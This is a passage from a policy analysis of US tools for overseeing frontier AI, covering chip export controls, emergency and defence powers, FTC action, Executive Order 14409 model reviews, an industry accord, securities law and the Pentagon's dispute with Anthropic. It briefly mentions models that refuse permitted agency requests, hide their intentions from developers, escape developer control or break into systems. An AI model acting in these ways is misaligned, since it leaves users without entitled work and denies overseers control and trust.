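Smuggling has weakened the controls from the start. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody counts smuggled chips, but even 10,000 chips would be enough for several training clusters like DeepSeek's.

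Prosecutors have caught only some of the chip smuggling. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced a case involving a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, or a little over 5,000 chips at roughly $30,000 each. A Texas company pleaded guilty. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is a small agency with very few officers abroad to check where exported chips end up.

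US officials suspect Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, of passing Nvidia chips to China. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. If even a tenth of those chips reached China, any resulting case would be several times larger than the one in Texas.

Other Chinese companies had no need to smuggle. According to a New York Times report cited by The Business Times, a firm called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. In July 2026 Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, was reportedly seeking more of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B300, for its next model, Kimi K4 (Chen, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*). Its plans depended on getting more of these chips, though Washington had never allowed their sale to China.

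The November rule should reduce this kind of access more than it reduces smuggling, because a licensed data centre has a known address, is bound by a contract and depends on an American supplier. Commerce also said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and named import restrictions and new licence requirements as possible penalties.

### Do the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

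Critics, including Nvidia, argue that the controls create a protected market for Chinese chipmakers. They say a company that can't buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei the money and customers it needs to improve. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2025 that its share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero.

Huang had an obvious interest in the argument, but the loss of market share was real. It doesn't show, however, that Huawei can make enough chips to fill the gap. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia sold millions. In December, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that Huawei's output was about 5 percent of Nvidia's, measured in computing power. He expected that share to fall to 2 percent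 by 2027 because Huawei's output, though growing, was growing more slowly than Nvidia's.

Huawei's output is low partly because the controls cover chipmaking as well as chips. Chinese factories can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and the December 2024 rule restricted the fast memory that AI chips need. Some of Huawei's progress came from evasion of the controls. The Center for Strategic and International Studies reported that TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, had made more than two million pieces of silicon for another company, and that they ended up with Huawei. The November 2026 rule tightens the checks that manufacturers like TSMC must make on such orders.

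Beijing was also trying to replace foreign chips long before 2022. It set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, and in 2025 it discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20 even after Washington had allowed it. Selling more American chips probably wouldn't have changed that policy much. Moonshot's search for Blackwells suggests that Chinese chips weren't yet good enough for its largest model, or that there weren't enough of them.

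The critics could still be right over a longer period. McGuire's forecast stops in 2027, and if China's chip industry catches up in the 2030s, the United States would have no leverage over Chinese developers. If very capable AI arrives within a few years, a temporary delay could be worth a stronger Chinese chip industry later. That trade looks worse if very capable AI takes longer to arrive.

### How chip controls do on the four tests

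BIS can put a rule into effect much faster than a legislature can pass a law. Its remote-access rule applied three days after filing, while California's SB 53 took about 12 months. But deciding to issue a rule can take as long as passing a law. BIS had known since 2009 that renting computing power fell outside its rules, and it left the gap open for more than four years after the first chip controls.

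Chip controls also constrain companies strongly, because a developer can't train a model without chips. Data centres and sellers can lose their supply of American chips, and in the worst cases the people responsible can go to prison.

Export controls do much less to constrain frontier development in the United States. BIS wrote that the November rule would undermine the ability of companies in countries of concern "to train advanced SI models", using the administration's current term for AI, "super intelligence". The rule does not require OpenAI, Anthropic or Google to test a model, secure it or delay its release. The controls could help safety indirectly if a larger lead over China made American developers feel able to slow down, but no rule requires them to do so.

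The controls are also only partly durable. BIS or the White House reversed the Diffusion Rule after four months, the H20 restriction after three, and the rule on affiliated companies after six weeks. Nvidia could reasonably treat any given limit as temporary and spend money lobbying against it. But the basic policy has lasted longer. Two administrations of different parties have kept the most advanced chips from China for more than four years, and Morrison Foerster describes the long-term trend as expansion "in fits and starts".

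Congress may soon make part of the policy harder to reverse. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to put three chip-control measures into the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

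The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify the location of exported chips, which would help counter smuggling. The MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands to match American controls on chipmaking equipment.

Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first backed the chip measures for the defense bill on 3 December, according to a Politico report relayed by Political Wire in *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed and that Congress could publish the final text within days. Neither chamber had voted on that text by 5 December, and supporters were still seeking Trump's approval.

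If the Overwatch Act passes, BIS won't be able to license Blackwell sales to China during the ban, regardless of any agreement between the president and Xi. BIS could still approve H200 sales case by case.

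## What can US agencies and the White House do with powers they already have?

Export law covers what leaves the country, so the chip controls place few limits on American developers, but other federal statutes apply at home. A 2024 LawAI memo on existing authorities ranks eleven groups of powers by how useful they would be for overseeing frontier AI. Apart from export controls and conditions on federal money, the most promising were the Defense Production Act, the 1977 International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair and deceptive business practices.

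### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to mobilize American industry for the Korean War, and has since widened the act's definition of "national defense" several times. Official guidance now includes cyberattacks, pandemics and "catastrophic disasters", which cover most of what people fear from frontier AI.

Section 705 lets the president demand information from companies. The Commerce Department has mostly used it to survey industries that matter to the military, and before 2023 it had last surveyed AI companies in 1994.

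Title I of the Defense Production Act goes much further, letting the president make companies fill certain orders before others and allocate materials, services and facilities. LawAI says a president might turn these powers into a partial licensing system by allocating chips only to developers that met safety conditions, or by ordering a developer that failed them to put other work ahead of a dangerous model. It thinks such use is unlikely. No president has used the allocation power since the Cold War, and during the Covid pandemic officials used Title I to get masks and ventilators made sooner, never to stop a company from making something.

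Competing AI companies that agree on safety standards, or on how fast to scale up training, risk an antitrust suit. Section 708 gives them a defence in court if the president approves the agreement.

Most of the act's powers lapse unless Congress renews them, and the 2019 renewal ran only to September 2025. So even a measure based on this old law depends partly on Congress.

### A reporting requirement that lasted a year

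Biden's AI order of 30 October 2023 used section 705 to require reports from frontier developers. Any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold California later adopted, had to tell the Commerce Department about the training run and how the run was protected, who held the model's weights and how they were secured, and the results of its red-teaming (trying to make a model do harmful things in order to find its weaknesses). The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data.

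Commerce was demanding reports by 29 January 2024, three months after the order and about a quarter of the time SB 53 took. But developers only had to report, so one could send Commerce an alarming test result and release the model the next day.

Critics said the act was about production, not restriction, and that AI was not a national emergency. LawAI found those arguments "legally dubious" but thought open-ended reporting was unusual, because each earlier survey had covered an industry at one moment. The requirement ended before any court ruled on it. In September 2024 BIS proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly, but had not finalized it when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. A final regulation would probably have lasted somewhat longer, since BIS would have had to withdraw it separately.

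The reports therefore continued for just under a year. In June 2026, 17 months after abolishing Biden's federal review, Trump brought back a form of it, this time voluntary (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*).

### Emergency powers

If a president declares an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 allows them to investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions involving a foreign country or national. LawAI suggests that a president could make American developers pass safety evaluations before selling subscriptions overseas. The act doesn't cover a purely domestic release, but every large developer has foreign customers and few would want to lose them.

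The act also exempts "informational materials", and nobody knows whether courts would count model weights among them. In 2020 two federal judges relied on this exemption when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. Biden's AI order used the act more cautiously. Commerce proposed in January 2024 that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report training runs that could produce a dangerous model, but it didn't finish that rule before Biden left office either.

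Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934, an older statute, grants a more drastic power in theory. During a war or national emergency, the president can close or seize certain devices that emit radio waves. The definition might cover most computers and data centres, since it includes equipment that could serve as a navigational aid beyond five miles. According to LawAI, no president has ever used the section, and it is hard to predict how a court would rule if one did.

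### What the courts would allow

The Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision ended forty years of judicial deference to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous laws. Judges can still find that Congress gave an agency discretion, but they then check that the agency stayed within its limits.

The major questions doctrine is a separate obstacle. When an agency claims a power of great economic and political significance, the Supreme Court expects clear authorisation from Congress, and broad or old wording may not be enough. The Court applied this doctrine in 2022 against a federal plan to shift electricity generation away from coal, and in 2023 against Biden's cancellation of about $430 billion in student debt. In February 2026 it ruled that the 1977 emergency act doesn't authorise tariffs, although the act lets a president "regulate" imports.

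These limits affect some of the powers in LawAI's memo more than others. Section 705 plainly authorizes collecting information, so a court would probably accept its use on AI developers. A licensing system based on Title I would be much more vulnerable in court, because it would make a major industry seek federal permission under wording that Congress wrote to get military equipment such as tanks built. But because courts are slow, a company that expects to win in two years may still comply in the meantime, particularly if it wants the administration's goodwill.

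### The Federal Trade Commission

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive" practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. It is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them.

Because section 5 covers practices "likely" to cause harm, the commission can sometimes act before harm occurs. LawAI takes the commission's data-security cases as a model. Congress never passed a general data-security law, but the commission sued many companies for careless protection of customer data, and most of them settled and accepted security requirements and outside audits. In several privacy cases, companies also had to delete models built from improperly collected data. The commission could similarly argue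 that releasing a poorly tested frontier model is unfair. LawAI saw little sign that the commission wanted to do so, and cites commentators who call section 5 an "awkward tool" for risks like weapons development.

The Federal Trade Commission has mostly acted against exaggerated claims and smaller companies. In September 2024 it announced five cases as Operation AI Comply. One was against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" and agreed to pay $193,000. Another was against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce detailed customer reviews not based on any real customer's experience. Rytr accepted an order not to sell a review-writing service.

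The Federal Trade Commission withdrew the Rytr order in December 2025, a year after making it final, though its orders normally last 20 years. In his AI Action Plan, Trump had told the commission to review orders that burdened AI innovation. He had also fired its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, and Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner who voted against the case in 2024, had become chairman. A consumer-protection order against an AI company can therefore be nearly as easy to undo as an executive order, even when the statute behind it stays the same.

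Section 6(b) of the same act lets the commission study an industry by ordering companies to answer questions, without accusing them of anything. In January 2024 it questioned Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about cloud companies' investments in AI developers, and its staff published a report a year later. In September 2025 it sent orders about companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, to Alphabet, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap, xAI and the developer of Character.AI. The commission asked how the companies tested for harm to children, made money from long conversations and enforced age limits.

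The FTC can't use a section 6(b) study to order a company to change anything, though the answers may lead to a case. But such a study could recover much of the information that the Defense Production Act reports used to provide. Nothing obvious stops the FTC from asking the same developers how they test whether their models can help someone make bioweapons, or who can access their model weights. So far it has asked about harms to consumers, which it exists to address.

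### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. According to the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies had 60 days to set up a review of frontier models. It works like this:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA), the signals-intelligence agency, and other agencies build classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks and other advanced computer operations.
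2. The NSA's director sets a threshold and decides which models reach it. Each of these is a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer that takes part gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can use the model to strengthen their defences before others get it.

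Section 3(c) bars reading any of this as authority for a mandatory licence or clearance. A developer can decline to take part, or take part and release the model despite unfavourable findings. The government's 30 days are also a maximum. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

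The tests cover only cyber capability. A model could be very good at helping someone make a pathogen, or at hiding its intentions from its developer, and still fall below the threshold. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a move from AI safety, which includes aligning a model with human values, toward AI security. It also warns of gaps if big developers stay out or if 30 days is too short to find a problem.

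Secret criteria make the scheme harder to check and to comply with. A developer may not know in advance whether its model counts, as the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both writes the standard and judges who meets it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres like MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already hold classified contracts and don't depend on AI companies for money. That seems sensible, though it would take some of the 30 days.

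Ropes & Gray expects the voluntary scheme to become less voluntary in practice. If most developers submit their models, a court might one day treat submission as part of reasonable care, and a developer that had not submitted its models would have to justify that decision after an accident.

The order also uses ordinary criminal law. Section 4 directs the attorney general to prioritize cases in which someone uses AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. This could worry developers whose agents have entered other people's systems, but the main computer-crime statute generally requires intentional access, and prosecutors would struggle to prove intent where an agent broke in without anyone telling it to.

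### The reviews and the unpublished framework

Federal testing of models began before the order. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's standards institute test major models before and after release. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to similar tests by CAISI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

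Private evaluators have also tested frontier models by agreement with developers. Before GPT-4's release in March 2023, a nonprofit now called METR tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources. This access depends on a contract, so the developer has a large say in what evaluators see, how long they get and what they can publish. An evaluator that finds something alarming can warn the company and perhaps the public, but it has no power to block the model's release.

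Officials finished the framework for the June order by its 1 August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Three days later the White House went over the framework with the industry but had no plans to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News. Companies that weren't at the meeting had to decide whether to join a scheme they hadn't read, a problem that Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* had raised beforehand.

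People briefed on the framework told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but not open models, whose weights anyone can download. This exclusion is odd because a company can restrict or withdraw a closed model if a problem turns up later but can't recall an open one, so testing before release matters more for open models. The usual defence, that open models trail the best closed ones, holds only until an open model reaches a dangerous level.

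By October the Commerce Department had reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to Curi. The results are secret, so it is hard to tell whether any review changed a release. The best evidence that the process affects timing is a developer's statement quoted by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The company expected "broader availability" of its models within weeks, while it worked with the administration on the order's framework and a repeatable process for later releases.

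### The June order to Anthropic

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing power, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter under export law requiring it to cut off access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to be sure of complying (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

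The two orders don't contradict each other legally. Section 3(c) limits only what section 3 can authorise, and section 5 preserves every power that agencies already had by law. One of those powers lets BIS tell a single company by letter that it needs an export licence, effective immediately. BIS had sent Nvidia the same kind of letter about its chips in August 2022. For Anthropic, the department also cited a provision of the 2018 export act on emerging technologies. Rozenshtein thought the authority plausible and the facts unclear, and the government had not released the letter, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

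This letter took a frontier model off the market within about a day, which no measure from Congress or the states has done. The executive branch can therefore stop a deployed model without a new statute, at least when the model has foreign users. The letter could not have stopped Anthropic from training the model or running it internally with American staff. The department published no standard that another developer could follow to avoid the same treatment.

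The letter may also have damaged the voluntary reviews. An unnamed legal expert asked in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* why a developer would cooperate if it believed government tests were inaccurate and could lead to a shutdown. But a developer that has seen a competitor's models suspended overnight has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the department. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all later took part in the reviews, which fits this second possibility better.

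### The September accord and the task force

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. This is the joint commitment signed on the day that Cruz stopped Warner's bill. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

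- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure they don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they turn up.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

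The accord's guidance for developers is broader than Order 14409's. It covers training as well as release, and biology and alignment as well as hacking. But the accord creates no regulatory requirements, and Trump called it only "morally binding". The auditors report to the board, so the government may never learn what they found. The board committee may also be less independent than it sounds. Zuckerberg, for example, controls most of Meta's shareholder votes and can replace its directors.

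The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, the kind of cooperation that section 708 of the Defense Production Act could protect from antitrust suits. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks treated it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. The accord mentions possible future laws or regulations but doesn't commit anyone to them.

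Trump also set up the task force that Scott Kupor co-chairs. It has 120 days to recommend a policy, so its advice should arrive around the start of February 2027. Curi describes a divided group in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles have quietly encouraged some oversight, while Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael worry about slowing development. Kupor said one outcome might be to divide AI regulation among existing agencies. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) mentions a plan for a 10-person board to oversee AI safety.

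### Does securities law give the accord force?

Kupor's argument that securities law gives audits and board reports their force depends mainly on Rule 10b-5, the general federal ban on fraud in buying and selling securities. An investor who sues a company under it has to prove roughly the following:

1. The company made a false statement of fact, or a statement that was misleading because of what it left out.
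2. The fact was material, meaning that a reasonable investor would have thought it important.
3. The company knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about it.
4. The statement was connected with the purchase or sale of a security.
5. The investor relied on it. For widely traded shares, courts usually presume this.
6. The investor lost money as a result.

A company is more likely to be held to a safety claim if the claim is specific. Courts routinely dismiss suits over phrases like "We take safety seriously," which are too vague to be false. But a company that says "An outside auditor tests every frontier model before we release it" and then skips the audit could be liable for misleading investors. The claim can count even if it appears in a blog post or an interview rather than a financial filing, as long as investors would reasonably pay attention to it.

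Even an unlikely event can be material. Under a 1988 Supreme Court decision, judges weigh an event's probability against how large its effect would be. A 1 percent chance of wiping out a company worth $2 trillion is an expected loss of $20 billion, which an investor would presumably want to know about. Judges don't literally do this calculation, but by the same reasoning, a company probably couldn't easily dismiss a credible internal warning of catastrophe as immaterial.

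Staying silent is much safer for a company. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that a pure omission doesn't violate the part of Rule 10b-5 on misleading statements. If an auditor tells the board that a model's safeguards don't work, the company can generally say nothing without committing fraud under that part of the rule, unless its silence makes an earlier statement misleading. So the threat of a suit could lead companies to say less about their audits.

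The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can bring fraud cases without proving that anyone relied on a statement or lost money, and it can sue private companies. Fraud rules therefore already apply to OpenAI, which was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors in September, according to Basu. The rules are stricter when a company first sells shares to the public. If its registration statement contains a material error, buyers can sue without showing that the company meant to mislead them, and the directors can be liable too.

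Anthropic's leaked prospectus for its share sale warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This makes it harder for investors to claim later that they weren't warned. But such a warning doesn't protect a company that describes a harm as possible when it has already happened. Facebook paid $100 million in 2019 to settle an SEC case over this, after telling investors that someone might misuse its users' data when it knew that someone had.

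The Boeing case is probably the best guide to how this would work after a disaster. Two of the company's 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The SEC alleged that Boeing and its chief executive then assured the public that the aircraft was safe, despite knowing about a problem with its flight-control system. Boeing settled for $200 million in September 2022, nearly four years after the first crash.

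Boeing's shareholders also sued its directors under state corporate law, which requires a board to make a good-faith effort to oversee the company's most important risks. A Delaware judge let the case go ahead in 2021, partly because no board committee had been responsible for aircraft safety, and the directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. This case supports Kupor's point about boards better than securities law does. Once a committee receives a bad audit, directors can't say they didn't know, and ignoring it could expose them to a suit. But that suit would be about harm to the company, and people outside it who were hurt by a model would have to bring their own.

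Securities law works best when a company has to make specific public statements, which California's SB 53 requires and the accord doesn't. If a developer publishes a safety framework under SB 53 and then ignores it, investors and the SEC can compare its conduct with what it promised in writing.

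## Can the government set rules for AI through what it buys?

The federal government buys from AI companies, so it can set procurement conditions, which are terms a company must accept to sell to it, without a vote in Congress. Courts give it wide freedom to choose these terms, since a company that dislikes them can decline the sale. The biggest test of this power on a frontier developer came in early 2026, when the Pentagon demanded a term that Anthropic wouldn't accept.

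### How a purchasing condition becomes a general rule

A condition on government purchases reaches other customers when the vendor finds it easier to change its product for everyone than to make two versions. In 1993 Bill Clinton ordered federal agencies to buy computers that met the Energy Star power-saving standard. The government was then the world's largest computer buyer, and although no law required it, most manufacturers put the features into their ordinary machines, so families and businesses got them too.

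Conditions can also apply to a contractor's suppliers. A prime contractor, the company that signs with the government, often has to put the same terms into its agreements with them. For example, the Pentagon's cybersecurity clause requires contractors to protect sensitive defence information, to report breaches within 72 hours, and to include the clause in their contracts with any subcontractor that handles such information. A small parts maker that has never dealt with the Pentagon can therefore lose its main customer if it doesn't comply. This matters for AI because much of the military's access to frontier models comes through contractors such as Palantir.

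### Why frontier developers can often say no

Frontier developers earn a very small share of their revenue directly from the federal government. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's agreement ran for two years, so it could bring in about $100 million a year, or roughly 0.7 percent of the company's annualized revenue of about $14 billion in February 2026. The same amount would be about 0.5 percent of OpenAI's annual revenue at the end of 2025, and less than 0.03 percent of the revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Civilian agencies paid even less, since OpenAI and Anthropic each offered them a year of access for $1 per agency.

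These figures leave out the government's influence over other customers. Anthropic estimated that losing all its business with federal agencies and defence contractors would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That would be at least 20 times what the Pentagon agreement could pay in a year. Anthropic had a reason to estimate high because it was suing over its losses, but more than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries about the dispute.

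A developer can also meet a condition by making a separate version of its model for the government. Training a frontier model is very expensive, but changing its instructions, filters or contract terms for one customer is fairly cheap. Anthropic already sold the military a version called Claude Gov. The commercial Claude has safeguards that can intervene when they detect harmful activity, while Claude Gov has only a limited monitor that can't. Claude Gov's usage policy also allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection.

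In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial Claude, which refused some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to fix this. A condition on how a model answers questions may therefore change nothing for the public. A condition on how the developer trains the underlying model or protects its weights would be harder to confine to one customer, because the customer's version and the public one start from the same model.

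### What federal buyers require

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, issued two memos on AI in April 2025. One, M-25-21, covers how agencies use AI. Before an agency uses "high-impact" AI, which can significantly affect people's rights or safety, it has to test the system and assess its likely effects. It then has to monitor the system and provide human oversight. These duties fall on the agency, though it may need the vendor's help to meet them.

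Its companion, M-25-22, covers purchasing. Agencies must stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without explicit consent, and must avoid contracts that make it hard to switch to another vendor. The memo also favours American AI products. Most of these are concerns any large customer would have. The memo doesn't cover national security systems.

The "unbiased AI" requirement comes from Trump's July 2025 order on language models and OMB's December 2025 memo, M-26-04. A model must be "truth-seeking", which includes being accurate and indicating uncertainty, and "ideologically neutral", which means its developer hasn't deliberately built in partisan judgments. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. They must ask vendors for basic documents such as an acceptable-use policy and a summary of the model's training, risks and test results.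 If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor broke these rules, the vendor may have to pay for removing the model.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can use, published a draft AI clause in March 2026. The clause would require vendors to report security incidents within 72 hours and hold contractors responsible for the developers whose models they resell. It would also require vendors to license their AI for any lawful government purpose, and bar the AI from refusing requests because of the vendor's own policies. After industry objected, GSA extended the comment period and left the clause out of the contract update it was written for.

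M-25-21 has the most safety content of these rules, but it covers harms such as a faulty system denying someone benefits. M-26-04 could make a developer disclose some safety tests, though it doesn't require the model to pass them. None of the rules addresses the risk that a model could help someone make a bioweapon or escape its developer's control. GSA's draft would even have removed one kind of safeguard, the developer's power to decide what its model won't do.

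Security checks for sensitive government work are stricter. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to get a Top Secret facility clearance, and the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new version of Claude before the military uses it. A version that fails isn't deployed, so these checks give the government control before any harm is done. But they protect the government's own systems, and Anthropic could still sell the same version to everyone else.

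### The Pentagon's demand

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under contracts that banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons fire without human involvement. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, a military AI platform, and the Pentagon asked the company to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two.

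On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand a general rule when he told his department, which the administration calls the Department of War, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's Emil Michael kept exchanging draft terms by email. Amodei also argued publicly for the limits in a long essay and a New York Times interview.

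Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, saying the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

The response came in stages:

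1. On the afternoon of 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies like the Pentagon.
2. A little over an hour later, Hegseth declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.
3. Michael wrote a four-page memo justifying the designation on 2 March, the next business day. Hegseth made the formal supply-chain-risk determination on 3 March.
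4. The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

Several agencies had cut off Claude within hours of Trump's post, before any formal determination. On the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received its letter, Michael was still emailing Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### The case for each side

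The Pentagon argued that a private company shouldn't have a veto over military operations that Congress and the courts allow. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. If exceptions would have worked that way, this is probably the government's best argument, because a commander under attack can't wait for a company to respond.

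Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports in the court record linked this to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael said the episode made him doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software working. Before the blacklist, Amodei had told the Pentagon that his company did not object to that use.

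Anthropic's argument was partly technical. Amodei said Claude wasn't reliable enough to make lethal decisions without a person involved. He also thought "lawful" was too weak a limit on surveillance, because AI makes things possible that lawmakers didn't foresee when they wrote existing law. The Pentagon could reply that Congress should fix outdated surveillance law, but Congress's record on AI suggests that would take a long time.

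The company also pointed out that it had no technical way to enforce its bans. Once Claude was running on a military system, Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked it, change the model or switch it off. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor. An early analysis in Lawfare, which covers national security law, conceded "some concerning vendor reliability issues" with Claude but found that the designation went beyond what the statute allows.

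The Pentagon had a good reason to buy from someone else, and Anthropic didn't dispute its right to do so. The Pentagon's reason for stopping a defence contractor from using Claude for unrelated work was much weaker. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act is also hard to reconcile with the designation, because it implied that Claude was essential to national security, and three days later he called Anthropic a danger to national security.

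### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two procurement statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. Section 3252 of the military code dates from a 2010 act and lets the defence secretary exclude risky suppliers from national security systems. Section 4713 of the public contracts code comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. A company has 60 days to challenge an exclusion under the 2018 act by petitioning the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic filed there and in a federal trial court in San Francisco on 9 March.

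| | Judge Rita Lin, San Francisco, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, No. 26-1049, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the section 3252 designation | The section 4713 exclusion |
| Who can pose a supply-chain risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
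| Does bad intent matter? | Yes | No |
| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, it should have had a chance to respond first | Yes, a chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Why the government acted | Largely to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Anthropic won on nearly every claim | The exclusion stands, by 2 votes to 1 |

Lin had temporarily blocked the measures in March. In her final ruling, she held that section 3252 is about covert sabotage and doesn't cover a company that openly insists on contract terms. She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. He had to explain to Congress which milder measures he had considered, but his letters didn't discuss any. The Pentagon's rules required a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. The government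 conceded that no statute let Hegseth ban contractors from all business with Anthropic.

Lin also distinguished buying from regulating. A government that declines or ends a contract acts as a customer, and courts give it more room to react to what a contractor says. But she found that a permanent ban across the government, combined with a boycott by private companies, went far beyond a customer's choice. These measures made a public example of Anthropic to deter others. She treated that as an exercise of governing power, so the First Amendment's full protection applied. The Pentagon remained free to stop using Claude.

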